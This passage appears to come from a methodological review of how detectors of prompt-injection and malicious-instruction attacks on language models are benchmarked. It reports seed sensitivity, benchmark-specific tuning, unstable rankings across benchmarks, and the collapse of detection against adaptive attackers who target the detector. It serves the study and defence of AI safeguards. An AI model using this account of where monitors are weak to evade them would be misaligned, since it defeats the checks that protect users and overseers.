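MTK's public code comes with one configured seed for each language model. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the evaluation with seeds 0 to 49 and ranked the runs by mean AUROC. The configured seed came first on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second on Llama-2. If the seeds were arbitrary and the four models independent, a result at least this good would occur about one time in a million.

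They don't speculate about how the developers chose these seeds, and there may be an innocent explanation. But the released configuration performs better than a user should expect with a new draw of reference prompts. The gap in mean AUROC is modest because that score varied relatively little between seeds.

Detection of a single family varied far more. On Mistral, MTK caught 100% of the SAA family with the configured seed, but across the 50 seeds its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The seed also changes the test prompts, so Tehabsim and colleagues then kept those fixed and redrew only the reference prompts, and the rate still ranged from 0% to 100%.

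Deliberate changes to the reference prompts had equally large effects. On Llama-3, replacing 200 malicious prompts with ones resembling SAA raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered that average from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who knows which families a benchmark contains can therefore improve a detector's score on them without making it better against anything else.

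### Why the number of families is the sample size

The 500 SAA prompts provide much less information than 500 independent attacks would, because they share one underlying request and MTK gives many of them nearly the same score. On Llama-2, slightly lowering the threshold raised false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%.

The confidence interval for the average detection rate depends on whether the claim covers only the families tested or also new families of the same kind. MTK's detection rates on Llama-2 range from 3.4% to 96.3% across the twelve families, with a mean of 57.0% and a standard deviation of 31 points. For a claim about these twelve families, the 95% interval for the mean is about ± 3 points, which accounts only for the sampling of prompts within each family. If the claim extends to new families, the twelve rates are the sample, and the t interval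 is ± 20 points.

More prompts per family would barely narrow that second interval, but about 39 families with the same spread would bring it to ± 10 points. Even twelve overcounts the independent families, because three of them are versions of one paraphrasing method that differ only in the language model that wrote the prompts. Qian and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they resampled whole families to compute their interval, as did Fomin in testing on left-out datasets.

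Detector rankings also depend on the benchmark. Liu ranked fifteen prompt-injection detectors by the share of attacks they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Kendall's tau, which is the share of detector pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, was 0.01 between the benchmarks BIPIA and AgentDojo. The ranking on one was therefore almost no help in predicting the ranking on the other. PIGuard came first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of attacks, and thirteenth on AgentDojo, where it caught 2.1%.

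Rankings can carry over better than this. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested detectors of tampering with industrial sensors and controls on a simulated chemical plant and a real sodium test loop, adding the same seven kinds of disturbance to the data from both. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three alarms a day, a version of tau that allows for ties was 0.54 between the two systems, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.67 from resampling the disturbances. About 22% of the pairs among ten detectors changed order.

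The catch rates did not carry over from the simulator to the real plant. For one disturbance, an artificial oscillation in the flow, the best classical detector caught 100% of altered readings in the simulator and 6% in the plant. The simulator results were therefore a very poor guide to how well a detector would work in the plant, although they gave a fair idea of which one to choose.

Changing the disturbance altered the ranking more than changing the plant did. The median tau between the two plants' rankings for the same disturbance was 0.60. Between rankings for different disturbances in the same plant, it was 0.42 for the real plant and 0.48 for the simulated one. For example, one detector measures how quickly readings change, so it performed worse than chance on sensors frozen at a false value but perfectly on four other disturbances. Blakely ran each of the eleven detectors with five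 seeds, and six gave the same AUROC to four decimal places every time. For those six, more seeds would probably have added little, but an eighth disturbance could have changed the ranking.

### Attackers who respond to the detector

Adding more seeds or more families of fixed attacks can't support a claim about attackers who adapt to the detector. Statistical inference extends from a sample to the population it came from, and fixed attacks were built without regard to the detector under test. An attacker who knows the detector, or can observe its decisions, looks for inputs it misses. Those inputs can be extremely rare in the original population, or absent from it, and still be the only ones the detector faces in use.

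Detectors can do much worse against attacks that take them into account. On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false-alarm rate, Yun and colleagues' system handled 99.3% of attacked images correctly under a standard attack, but between 21% and 23% when the attack took the detector into account. The standard deviation over five runs reached 8 points, much larger than in their main tables. Combining the detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks raised the share of images handled correctly to about 93%, so a detector that does badly alone can still be part of a strong system.

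Attacks that adapt to the detector can also change which detector scores higher. In another test, the rival detector BEYOND scored 88.4% against the other detector's 75.4% when the attacker could make only small changes to the image, but 13.8% against 33.7% when the attacker could make larger ones.

Tehabsim and colleagues, Granese and colleagues, and Blakely all state that their attackers did not adapt to the detectors, so their rankings apply to known, unmodified attacks. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports separate results for fixed and adaptive attacks on its adversarially trained detectors, each with a standard deviation and a t interval over three training seeds. The interval for adaptive attacks describes how much the result varies across training runs for that particular attack procedure.
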